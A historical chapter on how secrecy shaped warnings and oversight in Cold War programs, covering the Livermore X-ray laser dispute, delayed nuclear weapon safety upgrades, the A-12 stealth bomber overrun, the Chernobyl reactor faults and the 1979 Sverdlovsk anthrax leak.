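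Roy Woodruff was the Livermore manager responsible for the work, and Edward Teller was its best-known advocate. Teller's idea for a fusion weapon had occupied the Berkeley theorists in 1942. The fullest official account of the two men's dispute is *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

In December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that the laser was ready for engineering and that a nuclear test had matched Livermore's predictions on three measurements, with "essentially quantitative agreement". Within a week Woodruff drafted a correction. He wanted to change "quantitative" to "qualitative", and to say that many physics questions remained open and that nobody had yet established a military use. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it,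 so he didn't. Batzel told the auditors that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist" and would not misread him.

A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a much brighter design called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Super-Excalibur was still mostly theory, and Livermore had not tested it in a nuclear explosion. Woodruff drafted a letter to Nitze that called such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel again preferred that he not send it. Batzel told the auditors that he had no problem with the technical comments, but he objected to Woodruff raising budgets with Nitze and wanted him to make his case in person.

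Woodruff did reach some of the people concerned. He met Keyworth briefly in February 1984, and a year later he spent about two hours going through Teller's letter in detail with Nitze. He never gave his view to McFarlane because he assumed Batzel would not want a letter sent there either. In April 1985, Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed CIA director William Casey. Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey, but he spoke to most of the others who had received copies of the briefing.

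Nobody had silenced Woodruff, but he left Nitze nothing in writing, while Teller's claims were in letters that an official could file, copy or hand to a successor. George Dacey, the president of Sandia National Laboratories, looked into the matter for the Energy Department in 1987 and found that Batzel had acted within his authority. He conceded, however, that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff's views had been better documented.

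### The case against Woodruff's account

GAO also found that Woodruff and others who spoke officially for Livermore had made statements similar to most of the ones he objected to. In January 1984, about two weeks after drafting his first correction, Woodruff addressed a memorandum to Keyworth and other officials that described two of the three test results as being in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. He added that nobody could judge the weapon's feasibility without more experiments. Livermore's official forecasts for the original Excalibur design, which assumed budgets the program never received, broadly matched Teller's.

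Soon after Teller's letters about Super-Excalibur's higher brightness goal, Woodruff also began to mention the goal in his own presentations. He was more guarded inside Livermore. A draft he circulated there said it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept", but he sent the Energy Department a different version.

The scientists the auditors interviewed disagreed about who was right. Most of those who gave an opinion thought it conceivable, or at least not impossible, that Livermore could reach Super-Excalibur's brightness within a few years, especially with considerable support. The auditors found no agreed figure that separated "quantitative" agreement from "qualitative".

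This is good evidence that the optimism went well beyond Teller and Wood, but not that it was justified. The auditors used the official channel's statements as their standard without checking whether those statements were correct. They did not search Livermore's records for anything like the most dramatic claim, the one about the desk-sized laser. In February 1986, more than a year after Teller had made that claim to Nitze, Batzel himself told a House committee that no data supported it. Some of Wood's figures also came from test results that Livermore later found to be wrong and revised in the summer of 1985.

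Woodruff had resigned his post by the end of that year. In April 1987 he filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran Livermore, alleging that Batzel had retaliated against him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says*, he complained that Batzel had downgraded him to an entry-level analyst and barred him from assignments that would give him visibility. A group of scientists, mostly opponents of SDI, made the letter public. Woodruff confirmed that it was genuine but called its release "totally inappropriate" and said the technical details were legitimately classified. The university's investigator attributed the dispute to a valid difference of opinion. GAO and the congressman who had requested its review agreed that GAO would not examine the grievance, so its findings do not settle whether Batzel retaliated.

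Soon after the auditors reported in 1988, Energy Secretary John Herrington visited Livermore. The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* reported that he said he favoured free expression within the laboratory but not scientists "going public on opposite sides" if that would damage it. He also said he would put his money on Teller, so a scientist who argued only inside the laboratory would ultimately have been appealing to a secretary who had already taken a side. Woodruff, who by then ran Livermore's work on verifying arms treaties, said he had noticed "subtle" attempts to keep information from him.

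In 1989 Representative Pete Stark pressed the auditors to retract their report, calling it inaccurate and biased. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reports that they refused, saying that Teller's letters had not been unwarranted at the time. They acknowledged that some of the scientists they interviewed might since have changed their minds.

Batzel discouraged a subordinate from contradicting a famous colleague in front of important officials, but a company director might do the same without any secrecy rule. Classification mattered more because it kept out the people who could have settled the question. In an open field, rival physicists would have seen the claim about the desk-sized laser and asked for the data. Even the Energy Department's investigators, Dacey and former Livermore director John Foster, were insiders. Readers of GAO's public report still cannot tell how much Teller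 and Woodruff disagreed, because the auditors had to replace dates with phrases such as "in the foreseeable future".

### Old bombs on alert

When the bomber crashed near Thule in January 1968, the conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, as had happened in a crash in Spain two years earlier. Soon afterward, the Pentagon issued safety standards that limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in any single accident such as a crash or fire.

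Earlier requirements had often given a figure of one in a million without saying what it applied to. Bill Stevens was the first head of nuclear safety at Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. He pointed out that if the figure applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 of them, the national risk was about one in a hundred.

The older weapons lacked two kinds of protection. The first was electrical. Sandia engineers burned and crushed components and found that they could behave unpredictably. For instance, a charred circuit board might conduct a current it normally blocked. Sandia's solution was to isolate the firing circuit behind barriers that only distinctive, deliberate signals could open, and to add a part that would fail early in a fire and disable the weapon. The second was a less sensitive explosive, which would be much less likely to go off in a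 crash and spread plutonium. It had a military drawback, because it holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the usual kind and so makes a warhead heavier for the same yield.

Robert Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia in 1973 and read the accident reports. He required the new electrical protection in all new designs, and he and his superior, Glenn Fowler, wanted the government to upgrade or retire the older weapons. Some Sandia managers objected that an upgrade would imply the laboratory had been imperfect, and that replacements were coming anyway. Fowler put the recommendation in a letter in 1974. Peurifoy recalled that the letter caused "fireworks" in Washington because it had destroyed officials' "plausible deniability". By Stevens's account, the officials mostly responded by asking for more studies.

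The engineers took burned circuit boards to their briefings. Stevens estimated that they had briefed about 2,200 people by mid-1985, some 800 of them from outside Sandia, and about 5,000 by 1990. They had more success with new weapons than with older ones, and new weapons with the electrical protection began to enter service in the late 1970s. In 1979 the Pentagon agreed to upgrade some older bombs as long as the cost did not interfere with buying new ones. Work on the Mark 28, a widely used bomb, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out.

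In September 1980 a bomber carrying nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Livermore director Batzel told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that a different wind could have made the result worse than Chernobyl. The older missile involved, the SRAM-A, nevertheless stayed on bombers on alert.

### Why action waited until 1990

Cost and military priorities explain much of the delay. Strategic Air Command wanted weapons that would work at once when ordered, and the military had some reason to distrust safety devices. In the 1960s a safety mechanism in a submarine warhead caused so much trouble that the Navy had to replace all the warheads. By the late 1980s the Air Force was also arguing that it had improved its fire precautions and would soon retire the remaining old weapons.

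Congress's armed services committees asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to examine the safety of nuclear weapons. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), they praised the military services' care in handling weapons but were concerned that serious issues "known for at least a decade" had gone unattended. They also reported that the upgrade program had given priority to making new weapons.

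The panel also found conflicts of interest. The existing safety groups were always chaired by someone from the service that used the weapon, and most of their members usually reported to that service. An officer who pressed a safety objection might therefore be obstructing his own employer. The Energy Department was supposed to balance the service's influence, but its senior weapons post had been vacant or held by an acting official for more than three years.

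The W88, a newer warhead for the Trident II submarine missile, shows that ignorance was not the main problem. In 1983 its designers chose the ordinary, more sensitive explosive, although Sandia and Los Alamos had recommended the safer one eleven years earlier. They also placed the warheads close to a rocket stage whose fuel could itself detonate. The panel described a general tendency in those years to favour light, powerful warheads and long-range missiles over safety.

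Secrecy weakened the engineers' case at the start. Peurifoy recalled that he was unaware of many accidents because he had no access to the records, and in the mid-1970s he learned that the services had stopped telling him about new ones. It is harder to argue that secrecy hid the problem from the officials who could fix it, because hundreds of them had sat through the briefings and had the clearances and budgets to act.

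Secrecy did keep the problem from people who had less reason to protect the budget for new weapons. Peurifoy's papers include a list of senior officials briefed at Sandia, which begins in 1975 but includes no elected official until January 1988. That year Gordon Moe, a former White House adviser, warned in a classified safety review he had led that attention to safety had waned. He briefed Pentagon officials on the review, to little effect. In 1989 Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia, and Peurifoy briefed him for half an hour. Glenn took the matter to the Energy Secretary, James Watkins, who raised it with the Defense Secretary, Dick Cheney.

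In May 1990 congressional committees held hearings and the *Washington Post* ran a series of articles on the weapons. In June Cheney temporarily removed the SRAM-A from bombers on alert, and in December he made the removal permanent. Publicity probably helped, as Stevens believed, but Watkins was already pressing the issue, and the end of the Cold War had made it easier to take missiles off alert.

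Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* later attributed much of the progress on the panel's concerns to the retirement of old weapons. That partly supports the Air Force's argument for waiting, since those weapons left service without exploding. But bombers had carried some of them on alert for sixteen years after Fowler's letter, and the lack of an explosion does not show how large the risk was.

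### The A-12

Critics of special access programs often cite the A-12, a cancelled Navy stealth bomber meant to fly from carriers. In January 1988 the Navy signed a development contract with McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics. The contract set a price ceiling of about $4.8 billion, with the companies paying any costs above it, and scheduled the first flight for June 1990.

One Pentagon office routinely forecast the final cost of large contracts by comparing spending with the work completed. Abba (2026), then a senior analyst there, recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that the office could not do this for the A-12 because the program was so highly classified. It got access on 26 March 1990, after Cheney had ordered a review of four major aircraft. One of Abba's colleagues saw the data that day and reported that the contract was a disaster. Gary Christle, who ran the office, checked the figures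 and forecast that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion.

Christle compared the contractors' monthly reports with records of earlier aircraft at the same stage. He had no special source. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) includes his statement that the problems were "readily discernible" from the data.

In July 1989 a Navy cost analyst with access to the secret A-12 aircraft program calculated that it could run $200 million over budget. That autumn the staff of the Pentagon's comptroller, its chief financial officer, drafted a projection of a $500 million overrun and a year's delay. They withdrew the draft after the Navy Secretary and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed with it. The Navy's program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, gave his superiors a lower estimate than his analyst's. According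 to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991), he believed that the contractors' performance would improve.

Christle's forecast was not communicated much better. Cheney heard it mentioned at two briefings, without emphasis. Betti telephoned the contractors' executives, one of whom admitted to a possible overrun of a few hundred million dollars at most. He then reported the companies' views to Cheney but left out his own staff's figure. On 26 April Cheney told Congress that the contractors would finish development within the ceiling.

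Betti later told the Department of Defense Inspector General that he considered Christle a very knowledgeable analyst but a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new to the A-12 because secrecy had kept his office out of the program. This exclusion delayed his analysis and gave Betti a reason to discount it.

In early May the contractors told Elberfeld that they would very probably exceed the ceiling. He wanted to brief Gerald Cann, the Navy's senior acquisition official. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Rear Admiral John Calvert refused to take Cann a problem without a solution, because Cann might "give me a solution I may not like". Elberfeld cut his points to one page, left it behind on Calvert's instructions, and kept quiet at the meeting with Cann. On 31 May the Navy ordered six aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors told the Navy that the first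 flight would be late, that they could not absorb the overrun, and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications.

Cheney had the contract cancelled in January 1991. The government had spent about $3 billion by then, according to GAO. The Navy had already disciplined three officers, and Betti had resigned. The two sides did not settle the resulting lawsuit until 2014.

### How much did access limits delay oversight of the A-12?

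The inquiries found cases where security rules obstructed oversight. Aviation Week (1990) reported that Navy headquarters never received a routine performance report on the A-12, because the software for preparing it ran on a computer in an uncleared building. Pentagon cost analysts who visited General Dynamics in January 1990 had to hand over their notes to the company for a security review, and one set disappeared. The company later concluded that the missing notes contained nothing classified. The Department of Defense Inspector General questioned any procedure that gave a contractor control over the notes of the officials checking its work. After the program was cancelled, GAO told Congress that it still lacked the access it needed for its own analysis.

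About eight months passed between the Navy analyst's warning and the day Christle's office got access. If his office had seen the same reports in July 1989, it might have raised the alarm before Cheney's review began. But more than two months then passed before the contractors' admission, and by that time the Pentagon had the figures and did not act on them. The comptroller's staff had also seen enough to make a good forecast, but the forecast did not help them.

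A Navy inquiry under Chester Paul Beach, one of the service's senior lawyers, concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if officials had used them properly. The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted the Navy's account and found no evidence that anyone in the Defense Secretary's office had intentionally suppressed Christle's projections. Abba recounts, however, that the Navy inquiry found an admiral had withheld bad cost news to avoid distracting a senior official from approving the next stage.

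People in ordinary programs behaved in much the same way. Christensen (1994), in *Cost overrun optimism*, compared forecast overruns with final ones and found that contractors and government staff were too optimistic throughout the contracts examined, whichever service managed them. Christensen also quotes Beach's view that an "abiding cultural problem" suppressed realistic estimates and had probably affected other defence programs. The A-12 also had other problems, including contractors with too little experience of its advanced materials and a fixed-price contract for technology that nobody had mastered.

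### What the cases have in common

In each program, the warning had to pass through someone with a reason to prefer better news. Batzel wanted to protect his laboratory, the Air Force wanted to buy new weapons, and Calvert wanted to save the A-12. The optimists also tended to have higher standing than the doubters. Teller was famous, the military owned the bombs, and the Navy's managers already had years of experience with the A-12 when Christle arrived.

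Warnings can be overruled without classification, as the Challenger engineers' were in a civilian program that Congress and the press could watch. Secrecy left insiders with fewer ways around an unwilling superior, though how much this mattered varied by program. It did the most measurable harm to the A-12, where it shut out an office that needed only a day or two to see the overrun. Officials refused to act on the older bombs because of money and military priorities, but secrecy helps explain why they could keep refusing for so long. The case for blaming secrecy is weakest for the X-ray laser, because the experts themselves disagreed and Woodruff reached several of the officials he wanted to warn. That case is also the hardest to judge, because the government withheld the evidence that would show who was right.

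## What did secrecy about reactor accidents have to do with Chernobyl?

On 26 April 1986, Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. Reactors of the same type had already shown the faults that destroyed it. In the American weapons programs, superiors usually failed to act on warnings. Chernobyl also raises a question about the last step in correcting a mistake, which is making sure that others whose equipment has the same fault learn of it.

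The Chernobyl station made electricity for civilians and belonged to the Energy Ministry, but its reactors came from institutes under the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made Soviet nuclear weapons and kept its accidents secret. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at that ministry's plutonium plant in the Urals. The explosion is known as the Kyshtym disaster, after a nearby town, because the plant's own town was secret. Officials moved more than 10,000 people out of the area but did not publicly admit the accident for over thirty years. They similarly hid the cause of the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

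### Two faults in the reactor

Soviet engineers called this type of reactor the RBMK. It was a block of graphite about 12 metres across and 7 metres high, with some 1,700 vertical channels for uranium fuel. The graphite slowed the neutrons so that they would split more uranium. Water flowing up through the channels carried away the heat and absorbed some of the neutrons.

Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. When more of the water in Chernobyl's reactor boiled, more neutrons were left to split uranium, so the power rose and boiled still more water. Most Western power reactors behave in the opposite way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, because their water also slows the neutrons, which the chain reaction depends on. If they lose the water, the chain reaction stops.

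The size of this steam effect depended on the state of the core. Engineers measure such effects in units of β (beta), the small share of neutrons that emerge some time after a fission instead of at once. These delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction's growth enough for control rods to work. If a change adds more than one β to a steadily running reactor, the chain reaction can grow without them, far too fast for the rods to stop. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the fullest technical account, is a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, usually called INSAG-7. It puts the effect of losing all the cooling water at −2β with fresh fuel, but +4β to +5β once the core held its normal mix of old and new fuel. The design documents had described the effect as negative in both conditions.

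The other fault was in the control rods. Rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them should reduce the power. But each RBMK rod had a 4.5-metre length of graphite hanging beneath it, which kept water out of the channel when the operators raised the rod. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water below it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power at the bottom of the core could rise. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so they took about three seconds to clear that water and 18 seconds to go all the way in.

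Both faults were worse when the operators had pulled most of the rods out. With few absorbers left in the core, losing water had a greater effect. More rods also started from the top, each with a column of water beneath its graphite, and fewer were already in position to absorb neutrons.

Engineers called the effective number of control rods in the core the "operating reactivity margin". Calculations after the accident showed that an emergency shutdown strongly reduced reactivity when the margin was about 30 rods. With 15 rods, it reduced reactivity by less than one β in the first six seconds, and with seven, it increased reactivity for the first eight seconds.

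The operating rules required a shutdown if the margin fell to 15 rods. The operators thought this limit was meant to help them keep the power even across a very large core. They also had no gauge for the margin. The equipment that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

### Leningrad, 1975

The 15-rod rule resulted from an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, on 30 November 1975. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs the accident mostly from memoirs. The night shift was taking one of two turbines out of service when an operator disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut down automatically. Xenon, the fission product that had stalled the first large reactor at Hanford, then began to build up in the core. It absorbs neutrons so strongly that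 the operators faced a long wait before they could restart.

The operators decided not to wait and withdrew nearly all the control rods to overcome the xenon. The chain reaction resumed in only one region of the core, which overheated as they raised the power. A fuel channel burst, and the plant later had to unload almost a hundred damaged fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies, and nobody told the people living nearby about the release.

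The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the Leningrad plant, investigated the accident itself. It did not let the Energy Ministry's staff take part or read the findings, although they were preparing to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, came to the control room the next day and asked to see the shift log, but he could not because the director had forbidden the staff to share such information with the Energy Ministry. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel.

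The investigators knew the steam effect was a problem, and in May 1976 a ministry commission called for a faster emergency shutdown system to counteract it, along with more calculations and experiments. Nobody had installed the faster system when Unit 4 exploded ten years later. The ministry did enrich the fuel slightly, add automatic controls and more rods, and set the 15-rod limit, but as the new fuel aged, the steam effect rose back towards +5β.

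The staff at Chernobyl therefore received a rule without the reason for it, which is what the colonel at Oak Ridge had wanted from Feynman. An engineer who thinks a limit exists to keep the power even may judge it safe to go below the limit for an hour, but would probably be more careful knowing that the emergency shutdown may fail there.

Accounts differ on how much the shift was to blame. Vitaly Abakumov, who was on duty that night, says that his colleague Mikhail Karrask raised the power too fast and got around a protection system to do it. Karrask wrote that the shift had saved the country from a disaster and deserved medals. The evidence for the secrecy is stronger. A Soviet commission whose findings the IAEA published also concluded that the people in charge of running RBMKs never learned the real causes.

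The day after the accident, the Soviet government approved the design of two more reactors for Chernobyl. One of them was Unit 4.

### Warnings in 1982 and 1983

In September 1982, fuel failed in Unit 1 at Chernobyl. The IAEA's advisers thought that this accident and the one at Leningrad had both exposed major weaknesses in the RBMK but had led to very limited changes at most. *Chernobyl*, a 1992 paper by the physicists Shlyakhter and Wilson, one of them from a Leningrad nuclear institute, includes the 1982 accident among those that Soviet managers failed to study or to report to all their engineers and operators.

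The next warning circulated more widely. In late 1983, physicists measured the rod effect directly while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania. Others found it that winter while starting up Chernobyl's Unit 4. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific supervisor, warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown could increase the reaction in some conditions, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It wanted the designers to change the rods, and the plants to limit how many were fully raised in the meantime.

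In February 1984 the design institute wrote to every RBMK plant that it intended to let operators fully raise no more than 150 of the 211 control rods. The others would have to stay at least half a metre inside the core. Neither this limit nor the new rods were introduced. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

The proposed limit was also inadequate. A Soviet commission that later examined these events, led by the engineer Nikolai Steinberg, calculated that a plant could have obeyed the limit with a margin of only three to five rods, well below the 15 that the existing rules required.

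### What the Soviet delegation told Vienna

The test on 26 April was meant to show whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The reactor's power had fallen almost to zero before the test, and the operators had raised it to only 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. Xenon had built up again, so they had withdrawn most of the rods. A later calculation put the margin at the equivalent of eight rods.

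The test began at 01:23:04, and for 36 seconds the instruments showed nothing alarming. Then an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Alarms for excessive power came on three seconds later, and within ten seconds the reactor was breaking apart.

In August a Soviet delegation under the chemist Valery Legasov explained the accident to an IAEA meeting in Vienna. The delegation blamed an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the operators. It admitted the steam effect but left out the rod effect. The IAEA's advisers found the explanation plausible and largely repeated it in their first report.

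Some Soviet insiders had understood the accident within days. On 1 May V. P. Volkov, who ran a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director blaming the rods and the steam effect, not the operators. The institute then compared 13 possible explanations with the recorded data and ruled out all but the rods. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had also concluded in June that the designers had made serious errors. He does not know why the account given in Vienna was different, but he assumes the weapons ministry persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

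Foreign experts worked out much of the truth from the delegation's figures. When some of them tried to reproduce the power surge, the steam effect alone did not easily account for it, so they looked for another cause and publicly suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. The foreigners had never seen the Ignalina measurements, but they were free to check the official story and had no reason to protect the designers.

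Steinberg was a senior official of the Soviet nuclear regulator by the time his commission began work in 1990. The design institute and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give it the instrument records. It got them only because a deputy chairman of the Supreme Court let the team read the evidence from the criminal case, which was radioactive and kept in a separate room. Many specialists from the weapons ministry's own institutes helped, and Steinberg credits them with most of the critical research.

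After this the IAEA's advisers withdrew several accusations against the operators. Running the reactor below 700 megawatts, for example, had not broken a rule, because no such rule existed until after the accident. The operators also had permission to disconnect the emergency cooling. The advisers still considered some of the operators' actions "most ill judged", particularly the decision to change the test plan on the spot. They thought the rods had probably been decisive but said that nobody knew for certain what had started the surge.

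### Was the accident an inevitable result of secrecy?

Shlyakhter and Wilson, who subtitled their paper "the inevitable results of secrecy", argue that people learn from mistakes, and that when a country hides its accidents, each plant can learn only from its own. They wrote that Soviet society was divided into compartments that communicated little with each other. Officials said this was needed to avoid panic, and it also let them conceal what they did not understand.

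Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test at Chernobyl, testified that he had not known of the earlier accidents at reactors of the same type. He presumably meant accidents at other plants, since he almost certainly knew of the 1982 accident at his own. In an article for Nuclear Engineering International, he wrote that nothing in the reactor's documentation warned that a low reactivity margin could make the emergency protection system raise the reactor's power. Dyatlov had an interest in saying so, because he had gone to prison for the accident and called the design its sole cause, but Steinberg's commission agreed with him about the documentation.

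The argument fits Leningrad well. The investigators had learned the lesson and the Energy Ministry's engineers needed it, but an official barrier kept it from them. The argument fits Ignalina much less well, because the designers wrote to every plant about the rod effect and physicists had measured it at Chernobyl's Unit 4. The information reached Chernobyl but was not added to the operating instructions. The plants' managers could have asked what had happened to the promised limit, but apparently none did.

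Secrecy also cannot explain why the designers did so little, because they had the information, and had known about the steam effect for years. In December 1984 a Soviet scientific council approved two expert commissions' plans to bring the older RBMKs closer to the safety rules, but the commissions had overlooked characteristics that later proved decisive. Models that could simulate such a large core in three dimensions became available only shortly before the accident, partly because Soviet computing was so far behind.

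Steinberg himself puts economics first among the causes. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export more oil and gas. Its factories could not make enough of the heavy steel vessels that the alternative type of reactor needed, but they could easily make parts for the RBMK. Burning the fuel for longer saved money but increased the steam effect. Operators were under economic pressure too. According to Yusov and colleagues, staff at Leningrad regularly broke the operating rules to meet electricity production targets, so a better explanation of the 15-rod limit might not have stopped every shift from ignoring it.

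Secrecy probably did more to protect the designers from pressure than to keep them ignorant. The office that supervised nuclear safety was part of the weapons ministry until 1984. Steinberg describes the ministry as brilliant but immune to outside oversight, criticism or competition, which made it arrogant. The IAEA's advisers believed that an independent review would surely have revealed the design faults. Insiders had already found the main ones, so a reviewer would have helped more by having the power to keep a reactor shut until somebody fixed it.

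"Inevitable" is therefore too strong. Shlyakhter and Wilson also blame bad design, management and regulation, and they point out that accidents rarely have a single cause, so removing any one of several causes may prevent an accident. Soviet industry was also capable of making the repairs. The authorities announced the main ones, including extra absorbers and a margin of at least 30 rods, less than a month and a half after the explosion.

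### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The American nuclear power industry made a similar mistake even without classification. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. Because of a misleading water-level reading, the operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The reactor was running at only about 9 per cent of full power, and they noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes, before it damaged the core.

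Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, saw that this could have been much worse at full power. In February 1978 he urged the company to send all its customers clearer instructions. His memo stalled while one department waited for another to answer a technical question. An inspector for the federal regulator also pursued the matter for months and got a meeting with two of its commissioners only days before the next accident.

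That accident came on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The same kind of valve stuck open, the operators again cut back the emergency water, and about half the core melted. No law had prevented anyone from telling the operators about Davis-Besse, but ordinary office delay kept the warning from reaching them. At least some of the Soviet failure to pass on warnings might therefore have happened without secrecy.

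The two countries differed more in what they did next. A presidential commission investigated Three Mile Island in public and published Dunn's warning within months. By the end of 1979, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its staff read reports of unusual events from all the plants, pick out those that could matter elsewhere, send out recommendations, and check during visits that plants have followed them. The federal regulator also set up an office to analyse operating experience. After Chernobyl, plant operators founded a similar worldwide association, which Soviet plants joined.

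INPO does not publish its evaluations of individual plants, partly because managers speak more frankly when they do not expect their words to be published. Its members can learn from each other's accidents without telling the public everything. The weapons ministry could similarly have shared the Leningrad findings with the Energy Ministry's engineers and still kept the findings from foreigners.

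Sharing reports does not guarantee that people will use them. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid leaking through cracks had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. A French plant had discovered the same kind of crack about a decade earlier. The Soviet industry could also have read about Three Mile Island, but the IAEA's director general observed that it had not acted on the lessons, including the need to study operating experience systematically.

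### What residents and doctors did not know

For several days after the explosion, the authorities did not tell the people of Kiev, roughly 100 kilometres to the south, what had happened. When Wilson asked about this in 1987, Legasov answered that officials should not confuse the public with something they did not yet understand themselves. Shlyakhter and Wilson found this view common among honourable people in the Soviet Union, who feared panic above all.

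Secrecy left people unable to protect themselves. In early May, officials in south-eastern Belorussia stopped private citizens from appealing to children not to drink milk. Cows were grazing on contaminated grass, and their milk carried radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid. Doctors in Ukraine and Belorussia could not mention radiation in a diagnosis, and the KGB often locked up their Geiger counters. Physicists at the Belorussian university could not publish their measurements until 1990.

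The report the delegation had given to hundreds of foreign experts in Vienna was secret in the Soviet Union. Just before the meeting, one of the delegates, Vladimir Demin, had removed about six pages on contamination north-east of Chernobyl from the version the experts received. He said Legasov had told him to, and Legasov said his own orders came from higher up. Legasov later told the Soviet Academy of Sciences that he had not lied in Vienna but "did not tell the whole truth".

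These restrictions also made it harder to find out how much harm the accident had done. Nobody could check the official dose figures for the 600,000 clean-up workers, and supervisors may have attributed some doses to the wrong people. In 1992 Shlyakhter and Wilson thought the reported rise in cancers had come too soon for radiation to be the cause and was probably due to better reporting. Later research confirmed a large increase in thyroid cancer among people who were children at the time of the accident, much of it caused by contaminated milk.

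## How did secret biological programs handle accidents and failed work?

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Doctors there were treating patients without knowing what had made them ill. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mostly affects grazing animals, but these victims had breathed in spores (the bacterium's dormant form) from Compound 19, an army site that produced anthrax as a weapon. The Soviet Union had ratified a treaty banning biological weapons four years earlier, so officials had a treaty violation to hide as well as an accident.

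### The missing filter

The best-known account of the cause is Ken Alibek's, in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). Alibek later became first deputy chief of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug-making organisation that was the cover for much of the Soviet biological weapons program. He was in Siberia when the leak happened, so his account relies on what plant workers and the officers who ran the clean-up told him afterwards.

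By this account, a technician removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe on the last Friday in March and left a note saying it needed replacing. The shift supervisor, Nikolai Chernyshov, should have recorded this in the logbook but did not. The night manager checked the logbook, saw nothing unusual and started the machines. A worker noticed several hours later that the filter was missing.

Researchers who helped investigate the outbreak give a different account in Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. They say a day crew removed two filters on 2 April to check them and later insisted that it had warned the operations centre, but the night crew never got the message. Alibek says that at first nobody alerted the defence ministry in Moscow, but the researchers say the compound's commander reported the accident to Moscow and the ministry told him to keep quiet.

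In both versions, a warning got lost between two shifts, which can happen in any factory, and nobody told the city. Secrecy had more to do with the plant's location. The army had set up its laboratory outside Sverdlovsk in 1949, and the city had grown around it by the time the ministry expanded production there in the 1960s. Residents could not object because they did not know the plant existed.

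### Nine days without a diagnosis

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) estimates that the leak occurred on 2 April. The earliest known patient fell ill on 4 April. Doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April. By the end of that day at least 21 people had died, and at least 41 more died later.

The delay mattered because antibiotics work well against inhaled anthrax before symptoms appear but poorly once the disease is advanced. Victims most often fell ill nine or ten days after exposure. If the army had told the city's doctors at once, they could have started treating people in the affected districts before the first recorded case.

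Officials instead blamed contaminated meat. Posters warned people against uninspected meat, guards at checkpoints burned what they found in vehicles, and police shot stray dogs. Medical teams disinfected patients' kitchens and gave antibiotics to their households. The people most at risk were those who had breathed the same air as the patients, including neighbours and workmates, so focusing on households made sense only if the cause was shared meat. Some measures were useful anyway. From mid-April, clinics offered vaccination in the district where most of the patients lived, and about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people eligible received at least one dose.

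Alibek adds that KGB officers posing as doctors took false death certificates to the victims' families, and that several traders went to prison for selling bad meat. He also heard that Boris Yeltsin, then the region's Communist Party chief, went to Compound 19 in a rage and demanded entry, but that the guards refused on the defence minister's orders.

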